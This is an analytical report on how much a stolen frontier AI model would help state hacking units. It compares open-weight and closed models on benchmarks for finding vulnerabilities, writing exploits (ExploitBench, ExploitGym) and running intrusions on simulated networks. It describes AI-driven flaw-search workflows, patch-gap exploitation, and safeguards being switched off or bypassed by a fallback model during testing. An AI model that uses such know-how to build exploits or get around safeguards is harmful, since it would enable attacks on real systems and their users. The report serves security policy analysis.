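### Chinese AI companies and the military

Whether Q is more than zero depends on what Chinese companies give their government. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so the authorities could probably demand early access to a model. There is less public evidence about whether hacking units get it.

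Zhipu has the most documented military connection. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, saying its research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The House committees later devoted an annex of their report to Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese military's cyber operations branch. They also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so the public case includes only part of their evidence.

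In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that this support went beyond access to its open-weight models.

A commercial tie to the military doesn't by itself shorten the lag, because PLA hackers can download GLM-5.3 like anyone else. The tie would matter if Zhipu gave them stronger models before release, trained a version for their work, or sent its engineers to help. The engineers' help could be worth more than a few weeks' head start, because the people who built a model usually know best how to get good results from it.

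### Distillation

Chinese models keep fairly close to the frontier partly because their developers distil American ones, training on the stronger models' answers.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' AI development and concluded that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, though their summary gives no figure for the time saved.

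The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out around June 9, 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. If the agencies are right, a closed model's answers went into a competing model within about five weeks.

The agencies say in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in September 2025, months after R1. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch. The broad accusation doesn't depend on this detail, but the error is a reason for caution about which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

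People also disagree about how good a distilled model can be. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the original's full performance and only appear comparable on selected tests. If so, test scores exaggerate what states already have, and a theft would add more than the lag suggests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had recently stopped being consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.1. The later Firefox result supports Lebovic's view, at least for building exploits. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 directly on cyber tasks, so a model that starts by imitating another can learn further skills of its own.

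GLM-5.3's scores already include whatever Z.ai learned from American models, so distillation is no reason to subtract months from the published lag. If American developers managed to stop distillation, Chinese models would probably fall further behind and a stolen copy would be worth more. A Chinese agency could also distil a model privately for hacking alone, and no public test would measure it.

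Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer uses only internally. For a state whose companies already distil every model on the market, an unreleased model is therefore the one most worth stealing.

### States that depend on other countries' models

Russia, Iran and North Korea rely on foreign developers to keep publishing weights. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Existing weights would remain available, since people everywhere have copies, but future improvements might stay in China. If they did, other states would fall further behind closed models, and the published lag between open-weight and closed models would be a less accurate measure of Chinese hacking units' position, because their best models would no longer be open-weight.

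If Russia lost access to new Chinese models, it could still use American open-weight ones. Amazon published the weights of one, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. Raschka found it 175 days behind the best closed models in general ability, and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The loss might therefore set Russia back a few months at first, and more if American companies also stopped publishing weights.

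Attackers don't always use the best model they could download. According to public reports cited by the House committees, someone used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had done worse than GLM-5.2 in AISI's July tests, and the stronger GLM-5.3 had been free to download for about a month at the time of the breaches.

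## Finding vulnerabilities

The published lag of four to seven months covers several hacking skills together, and closed models' lead varies from skill to skill. Their lead is probably smallest in vulnerability discovery, at least when the software's source code is public. Discovery ends when someone can show that a flaw exists, often with an input that crashes the program. Building an exploit from that flaw is a separate step.

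### How models search code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to look for flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies then worked in parallel on different files, starting with the most promising, and could run the program to test suspected flaws. Another copy reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones.

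A human expert has to choose a few files to read closely, while a model can read all of them several times. If it has a probability p of noticing a particular flaw in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw on each attempt needs nine attempts for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A weaker model with a 5 per cent chance on each attempt needs 59, so it costs less overall if each attempt costs less than about 15 per cent as much. But if the weaker model can't recognise the flaw at all, further attempts don't help.

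More attempts also produce more false alarms. Suppose that five files in a thousand contain a flaw, and that a model catches four of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 995. Someone then has to check about 104 flagged files, only four of which contain a flaw.

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes using a small open-weight model from Google to scan about 50 files from the operating system FreeBSD. The files contained a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. The scan produced 30 findings. One was a real defect, but not the one the researcher was looking for. The same model then checked whether an attacker could reach the code in each finding, which cut the list to five. When the researcher ran the model again on the file containing the known flaw, it found the flaw in all 17 runs.

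Memory errors are the easiest flaws to check, because standard tools detect them automatically when the program runs. Anthropic's older model Opus 4.6 sent Firefox's developers 112 reports of memory errors, all of them correct. But many crashes are useless to an attacker. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), CyberGym's researchers collected 759 crashes and confirmed nine zero-days among them by hand. Other flaws, such as a missing permission check on a website, cause no crash.

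### What Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video program that researchers test heavily, for 16 years. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The FFmpeg search cost roughly $10,000.

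Anthropic said the model had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave 89 per cent of them the same severity rating as the model had. Developers had patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws by then, so Anthropic published few details.

Anthropic's own tests give some idea of how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models, which these numbers don't show. On about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview's lead over the newer Opus 4.8 was smaller. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites a later Anthropic test on the same collection of software, in which Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.8 61.5 per cent. Mythos 5, the successor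 to Mythos Preview, reached 80 per cent.

Epoch AI also counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations. In April the total was 142 per cent above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262 per cent above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, so the firms might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model. The same doubt applies to Mosk's finding that Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures.

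Results vary by project. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a small and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already scanned the code. The developers of Firefox, which is much larger, credited the model with finding 271 of the 423 security flaws they fixed in April, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester.

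Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in building exploits but not clearly one in finding vulnerabilities. In finding them, the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Those advantages help a good deal when most of the work is checking possible flaws.

### The dispute over cheaper models

Within days, AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, disputed that such work needed a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheap models the single function (a small unit of code) that contained the FreeBSD flaw. All eight spotted it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

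But Fort had already done the searching, and confirming a flaw in a few dozen lines of code is much easier than finding it in millions. The penetration tester adds in the essay that Fort's question about OpenBSD hinted at the cause of the problem. The models also reported flaws that did not exist. When Fort gave six of them the corrected FreeBSD code, three reported a vulnerability in every run and only one correctly reported none every time.

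Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five publicly available models the whole file containing each flaw and let them try eight times. None correctly identified either flaw. Most did considerably better when given only the relevant function.

In *System Over Model*, Fort describes how AISLE then scanned a whole codebase, running one of OpenAI's smallest models over some 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core. Hundreds of possible defects passed the automatic checks. The team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones and found several real defects, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still undetermined. Model fees for this and the team's related experiments came to less than $100, excluding the cost of human work.

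This answers part of the objection, because cheap models can find new flaws in a large codebase without anyone telling them where to look. But Fort didn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way, and expected the simple scanner to miss many of the harder flaws that AISLE's full system had found elsewhere.

Stronger public models came closer to matching Mythos. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD finding, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, for under $30 per file. They only partly recovered the FFmpeg flaw. Both models are closed, but open-weight models had matched Opus 4.6 on government cyber tests by June.

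### Newer open-weight models

The open-weight models in the April dispute were much weaker than those a state can download today. In *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that its model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Mythos 5 a score of 83.8 per cent, but Z.ai's table labels that score "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights. The label probably means that another model took over when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, so Mythos 5 itself might score higher.

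CyberGym is also a poor measure of discovery, because the model doesn't have to find an unknown flaw. It is given descriptions of 1,507 old vulnerabilities and has to produce an input for each that crashes the program. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached the highest possible score, in which case a difference of less than one point would not be meaningful.

Semgrep's tests are closer to real discovery. Models look for places where a web application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. The F1 score combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of known flaws it finds. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent in June, against 37 for Anthropic's coding tool running Opus 4.6 and 28 for the same tool with newer Opus models. Finding flaws with GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents per real flaw.

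That result came from one run on one kind of flaw, and it did not hold up well in later testing. By mid-August, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reported scores of 26.8 per cent for GLM-5.2, 23.8 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 65.6 per cent for Opus 5, the newest Claude model in the test.

Later that month, in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Mythos found only 20 of 144 known flaws, fewer than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. This is weak evidence about what Mythos's weights can do, because Semgrep could run it only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored its results differently from the other models'. For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing the software around the model changed the share of flaws found by a factor of 6.5.

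The best evidence on open-weight models comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), which tested 24 combinations of models and tools on a real web program. Nobody had published the program's flaws, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The open-weight GLM-5.3 found the most confirmed security flaws, averaging 121 per run, compared with 95 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76.5 for Opus 5. About 15 per cent of GLM-5.3's reports failed the checks, roughly the same share as for Opus 5 but more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 6 per cent.

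No model found all 265 flaws that the runs turned up between them. GLM-5.3's two runs found 160, and 38 flaws were found by only one model. A state that added a stolen model to several open-weight ones would therefore probably find some flaws the others had missed, even if the stolen model were no better overall. It could get some of the same benefit by adding another open-weight model.

This study covered only one program and did not include a Mythos model. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) used harder targets, including the browser components V8 and SpiderMonkey. Open-weight models verified so few flaws in it that the researchers left them out of a comparison of successful runs. These results date from May, before GLM-5.3 came out.

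### Software without public source code

Much of the software a state wants to break into, such as Windows or the software in a commercial router, comes without source code. The attacker has only the finished program, which a tool called a disassembler can turn into partly readable code. Closed models have a much larger lead over open ones in finding vulnerabilities in these programs than in software whose source code is available.

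*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 core components of Windows. Each model had a disassembler and the same output limit, but no hints about where flaws might be. A reported flaw counted only if it made a fresh copy of Windows crash. Galea Curmi and Wilde had also tested three of these models, and both studies included an OpenAI flagship model.

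| Model | With source code: flaws per run in a web program | Without source code: flaws in Windows |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 121 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 83 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 76.5 | 56 |
| OpenAI flagship (closed) | 95 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 116 (GPT-6 Sol) |

The best open-weight model in the Windows test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, found 19 flaws, about a sixth as many as GPT-6 Sol. Looking in more places wouldn't have helped much, because GLM-5.3 opened 113 of the 154 functions in which some model found a flaw but correctly reported flaws in only 13. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model, also gained more from a longer budget. It found 43 new flaws in the last third of its budget, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found two.

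The sixfold gap probably exaggerates the advantage for an attacker. Three quarters of the findings came from three components that read disk images. In the other nine components, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5 each found 17 flaws and DeepSeek's model found eight. Of the two most serious kinds of flaw, GPT-6 Sol found 24 and DeepSeek's model found nine. DeepSeek's whole search cost $208 and GPT-6 Sol's cost $4,318, so a state could run the cheaper model about 20 times for the same money, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether fresh runs would keep finding new flaws. The open-weight models also ran inside Codex, OpenAI's agent software, which may not suit them.

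Even after these adjustments, the closed models found at least twice as many flaws. The test didn't include a Mythos model, so an unreleased model could have a larger lead. An elite unit might need such a model less if it stole source code. Microsoft acknowledged that the SolarWinds hackers had viewed some of its code.

### What states already have

States had ways to get vulnerabilities long before AI could find them. China has the most organised supply. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that make network products to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The Atlantic Council later found that the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, which runs many of China's hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably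 contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of zero-days.

Hacking contests are another source of vulnerabilities. In 2018, China discouraged its researchers from entering foreign ones and started its own, the Tianfu Cup. That year's winning iPhone exploit reportedly reached Chinese intelligence, and hackers used it against Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw.

Other states can buy the vulnerabilities and exploits they lack from brokers, who pay researchers for them. In 2023 a Russian broker, Operation Zero, offered up to $20 million for exploits that could take over a phone. That price was for finished, reliable exploits, and a newly found flaw is worth far less. In 2025 a former executive of a US defence contractor pleaded guilty to selling stolen exploit components to a Russian broker.

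The evidence suggests that elite units rarely run short of flaws in general. Google counted 75 zero-days that attackers of every kind used in 2024, and the true total must be higher because some use stays secret. Kim and colleagues' agents found 146 flaws in Windows that still worked on a version released nine months later, for about $53,500 in model fees. Only about a quarter of the findings in their main comparison were of the two most serious kinds, but a state could easily afford many such searches.

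If a unit has a hundred promising flaws but only enough staff to turn ten into exploits, finding another two hundred gives it a better choice of flaws but not more exploits. The extra flaws may be easier to exploit, or they may be in software that a particular target uses. When an elite unit is short of exploits, the shortage is usually for specific systems. It might have several ways into Windows but none into the telephone exchange it has orders to watch.

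Newly found vulnerabilities also replace ones that stop working. RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders would find and disclose about 6 per cent of a secret stock of zero-days within a year. Defenders using AI are likely to raise that rate, so a hacking unit would have to find more just to keep its stock the same size.

### How much a stolen model would add

A stolen model would probably add little to a state's ability to find flaws in software with public source code. In the one large comparison on unpublished flaws, GLM-5.3 found more than the closed models did. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 in causing crashes was only about 25 per cent. Fewer false alarms would save the unit's experts some time.

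The Windows test suggests that, in software without public source code, a unit with a stolen frontier model would find two to six times as many flaws as it would with the best open-weight model and the same output budget. The gain in useful flaws would be smaller, because many would only crash a machine or add to a stock already larger than the unit can use. China would gain the least, since its reporting rule already supplies it with flaws. Russia's elite units would gain somewhat more. A second-tier service could already find plenty of new flaws with GLM-5.3, and with either model it would need the skill to exploit them. The theft would add most for a unit that needs a way into a particular closed-source product and has no known flaws in it.

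## Turning vulnerabilities into working exploits

A hacking unit that already knows of more software flaws than its staff can use would gain most from a model that can turn them into exploits. Closed models were far better at this than open-weight ones until August 2026, when GLM-5.3 nearly halved the gap.

### The exploit ladder

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can often crash it, but that only interrupts the program. To spy on the machine, an attacker needs the program to run their own code, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution. They picture the stages between a crash and arbitrary code execution as a ladder.

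ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, scores models on the ladder. It divides exploit development into 16 capabilities in five tiers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

| Tier | What the exploit achieves |
|---|---|
| T5 and T4 (lowest) | It reaches the flawed code and triggers the flaw |
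| T3 | It controls some of the program's memory, but only inside a walled-off area |
| T2 | It controls memory outside that area |
| T1 (highest) | It controls what the program does next and, at best, runs the attacker's own code |

The upper tiers are hard because software makers have spent decades adding defences there. Browser makers assume attackers will find flaws, so they put further barriers around the code most likely to contain them. An attacker has to understand in detail how the program manages its memory and get past each barrier, sometimes using a separate flaw for each. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, and a routine update can break a working exploit.

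In 2017 RAND studied a private collection of zero-day exploits and found that developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Three weeks of a specialist's time is not much for a state, but few specialists can write exploits for modern browsers or phones, whose defences have improved since 2017. Brokers therefore offer millions of dollars for the hardest exploits.

### What the models scored

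ExploitBench's 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs in web pages. For each one, the model gets a version of V8 that still contains the flaw, along with Google's patch for it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. A grading program then runs the exploit and checks which of the 16 capabilities it achieves. For the higher tiers, the program repeats the check with V8's memory arranged differently, so an exploit that works with only one arrangement fails. The score is the average share of the 16 capabilities achieved across all tasks.

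In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that the leading US models achieved full code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the US models' average score at 76.2 per cent, more than twice Kimi K3's.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse here than on general tests. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trains on Claude's answers gets few examples of exploit development. If that is right, stealing the weights would give a state a skill that its companies can't easily copy by training on the model's answers.

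But a company can also teach the skill directly. In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5, eWeek reported. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from about two months of further training. Exploit development suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether an exploit worked.

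Japan's AI Safety Institute repeated the test in October and got a similar score. The Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) also gives CAISI's score for GLM-5.3, which was about 9.8 of the 16 capabilities.

| Model | Who published the score | Average score | Full code execution (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (closed) | Z.ai, August | 78.0% | – |
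| Leading US models (closed) | UK and US institutes, July | 76.2% | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | US institute, September | about 61% | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Z.ai, August | 54.4% | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Japanese institute, October | 52.1% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Japanese institute, October | 32.6% | 1 at most |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | UK and US institutes, July | 32.2% | 0 |
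| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | UK and US institutes, July | 24.4% | 0 |

GLM-5.3's three scores differ partly because the testers counted attempts differently. The Japanese institute gave the model one attempt at each task, and CAISI took the best of three. Z.ai also ran each task three times and, according to *GLM-5.3*, credited the model with every capability it showed in any run.

The averages make GLM-5.3 look closer to the leading US models than it is. A task with full code execution earns all 16 points. The US models' 20 such tasks account for about 49 of their 76 percentage points, while GLM-5.3's seven account for 17 of its 52. About two thirds of GLM-5.3's score comes from exploits it did not finish, compared with about a third for the US models. An unfinished exploit still saves a skilled developer work, but a service without skilled developers can't do much with it.

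A thief would also have to choose carefully which model to steal. Opus 4.8, a closed model, scored much lower than GLM-5.3. The safeguards on Anthropic's public service might have lowered its score, but on this evidence a state that stole Opus 4.8 for its exploit skills would have wasted the effort.

Software settings can matter more than the choice of model. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 3.8 per cent because it never submitted anything for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings that control how the surrounding software handles the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 52.1 per cent. They could not tell which of the three had made the difference. An intelligence service could make the same mistake with a stolen model and conclude that it was useless. Suitable software isn't hard to get, though. Z.ai ran its own tests of GLM-5.3 in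 Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available coding tool.

### Wider tests

V8 is a single piece of software, and a model might happen to be good at it. ExploitGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and several other institutions built, covers 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and many open-source projects. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. It then has to break into a running target and retrieve a secret that the target has just generated.

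Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15, with a limit of two hours per task and the targets' extra defences switched off. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret on another 69 tasks without using the intended flaw. In Z.ai's August results, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, with six hours per task.

The difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was even larger in Anthropic's own Firefox test. Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs web programs, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it built working exploits 181 times and came close another 29 times. The exploits had to work only against that part of Firefox running alone, without the rest of the browser's defences.

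These results suggest that a better model's lead grows as the task moves from crashing software to exploiting it. Mythos Preview caused about twice as many simple crashes as Opus 4.6, solved ten times as many ExploitGym tasks and built 90 times as many Firefox exploits. The last ratio is so large mainly because Opus 4.6 built almost no Firefox exploits. The three tests used different software, and Anthropic ran all of them on its own models. ExploitBench shows the same pattern, and its creators checked Anthropic's results and transcripts. They found that every model could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past T3.

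Another test resembles North Korea's theft of cryptocurrency, some of which sits in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer funds automatically. Anthropic gave its models 12 contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. In a simulation with eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model, and was the only model to steal from all 12. A few valuable contracts accounted for a large part of the difference, so a different set of 12 could give a quite different figure. North Korea's biggest thefts have also depended on deceiving people, which this test doesn't measure.

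### The September report on GLM-5.3

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights a little over three months later, and Fasano and colleagues wrote in their September report that such models had arrived.

The public scores mostly support them. GLM-5.3 averaged between 52 and 61 per cent on ExploitBench, depending on the tester, which is close to Mythos Preview's 57 per cent. But GLM-5.3 is probably still somewhat weaker at finishing exploits. It reached full code execution on seven ExploitBench tasks with one attempt at each, while Mythos Preview reached it on 21 when its testers combined six attempts at each. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed fewer tasks in six hours than Mythos Preview did in two, although the testers may not have used the same settings.

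When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the corrected source code becomes public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the correction to learn what the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such corrections to build exploits against the complete browser for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits need only one click from the victim. Any state can now download GLM-5.3 for free and do the same.

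The September report greatly weakens one version of the claim that a stolen model would add most to exploit development. In July, no open-weight model in the official tests had completed a V8 exploit, so a state that stole a leading US model would have gained something it could not download. A state that steals Mythos Preview today gets a model only slightly better than GLM-5.3.

Stealing a newer model would still add a good deal.

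| Best open-weight model | Best closed score on ExploitBench | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, tested in July | 76.2% | 52 points |
| Kimi K3, tested in July | 76.2% | 44 points |
| GLM-5.3, August | 78.0% | 24 points |

Mythos 5 completed nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3, and the leading US models reached full code execution in V8 nearly three times as often. The gap in finding Windows flaws is at least as large, with the best closed model finding between two and six times as many as the best open-weight one. I still think the advantage in writing exploits would be more useful to a thief, because most hacking units can find more flaws than they can exploit.

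The gap has probably grown again since August, because October's best closed models lead GLM-5.3 on Barry's cyber index by about twice as much as Mythos Preview does. Epoch AI built the index from about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit construction, but a combined score can't show how many more exploits that lead represents.

### From a benchmark to an operation

The July test resembled a theft in one way, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards around the US models. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits, so the test compared models that would all attempt them.

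In other ways the tests are easier than real operations. They give the model the flaw in advance, and ExploitBench also supplies the patch. This matters little for a service that relies on known flaws, since it would start from the same published patches. For zero-days, the model also has to find the flaw. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which models had to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software. Kimi K3 made progress but completed none of the tasks. GLM-5.2 had not completed any either.

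In a search of about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview found new flaws that gave it control over ten fully patched programs. In one case it combined four flaws into an exploit that got past two layers of a browser's defences. But even a very good model can't turn every flaw into a dangerous exploit. Mythos Preview failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it had found in software that cloud companies use to keep customers apart, and Carlini and colleagues thought the 16-year-old flaw it found in FFmpeg would be hard to exploit.

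The 41 V8 flaws are also publicly known, so a model may have seen analyses of them in training. The Japanese institute said it could not tell from its results whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its exploits or remembered parts of them. Recall can't explain everything Mythos Preview did. For one V8 flaw, it carried out a plan that nobody had published. One of ExploitBench's creators had privately discussed the plan with another expert and dismissed it as too complex.

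Full code execution in V8 is also only part of a browser attack, because it gives the attacker roughly the control of one browser tab. To reach the rest of the computer, the attacker needs to get past further defences that ExploitBench doesn't include, so a state would get fewer complete attacks than the test's count of finished exploits.

Then the exploit has to work on someone else's machine. Suppose that it succeeds nine times in ten and a unit uses it against ten people. The chance that at least one attempt fails is

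1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

A failed attempt against a real target may crash the browser and leave traces, and if a defender recovers the exploit, the software maker can fix the flaw for everyone. In a laboratory, a failure costs another few dollars of computing. Mythos Preview has also shown some skill at making exploits reliable. For one flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time, it built one that worked almost every time. But unlike a tester, who has a copy of the exact software version, a state often has to guess which version and settings its target uses.

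Computing costs would not hold a state back. The Japanese institute spent about $679 running GLM-5.3 on 41 tasks, or less than $100 for each of the seven that reached full code execution. The whole run took about 74 hours. Even if complete attacks cost a hundred times as much, they would be cheap compared with what brokers charge for exploits. A state would spend more on the people who test an exploit against different versions of the target, repair it after updates and decide when it is safe to use. An elite unit already employs exploit developers who can do this.

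People without formal security training can get surprisingly far with an AI model. Anthropic engineers with no such training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. They didn't have to use the exploit on a network where someone might notice.

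## Running intrusions

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one machine, while the files worth stealing are on another. The attacker still has to carry out the rest of the intrusion, and a model that writes good exploits may be bad at that.

The attacker has to plan many steps, because they see only a little more of the network from each new machine. When something fails, they have to work out why and try another way before the failures set off an alarm. They may have to stay hidden for months. They also have to know what is worth taking, as the SolarWinds hackers did when they picked a few organisations out of thousands.

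Public tests give a fair idea of how well models plan and recover from setbacks. But most set a fixed goal, so they don't test a model's judgement about what to steal, and they barely test stealth.

### The Last Ones

Much of the evidence on planning comes from The Last Ones, the range on which GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11. AISI built it to resemble a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate parts. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A run stops once the model has used 100 million tokens.

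UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. By July the leading US models were finishing more often than not, and UK AISI and CAISI found that an open-weight model could occasionally finish too.

| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models (closed), July | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best |
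| Mythos Preview (closed), April | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight), July | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed), April | 16 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight), July | 11 | none reported |

Kimi K3 got about as far on average as Opus 4.6, a closed model five months older. These results predate GLM-5.3.

A small difference in reliability matters a great deal over 32 steps. If a model has the same chance p of getting through each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is

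p^32

If an attack had 32 equally hard steps and a single failure ended it, a model that finishes 65 per cent of its runs would need to succeed at 98.7 per cent of steps, and one that finishes 10 per cent would need to succeed at 93.1 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry them. But they suggest why a model that seems slightly better on short tasks can be several times more likely to complete a whole attack.

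A hacking unit could make up for a weaker model by running it more often. At one success in ten, Kimi K3 would need 22 runs for a 90 per cent chance of finishing at least once, while a model that finishes 65 per cent of the time would need three. The 22 runs would cost only about $1,000 at the $46 AISI estimated for a full run with GLM-5.2. On a real network, though, each failed run gives the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

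The Last Ones range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also deliberately built in a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. Many real networks fit that description, and a state doesn't have to steal a model to attack them. A stolen model would mainly make attacks on such networks more reliable.

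AISI also has a range called Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment and so is a closer test of sabotage. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is little help in judging how well it would handle the industrial part.

### Better-defended networks

Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's newer ranges, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate, and software on the machines detects and blocks attacks automatically. The models had to take control of the Windows systems in the research part, and AISI did not plant a route for them to find.

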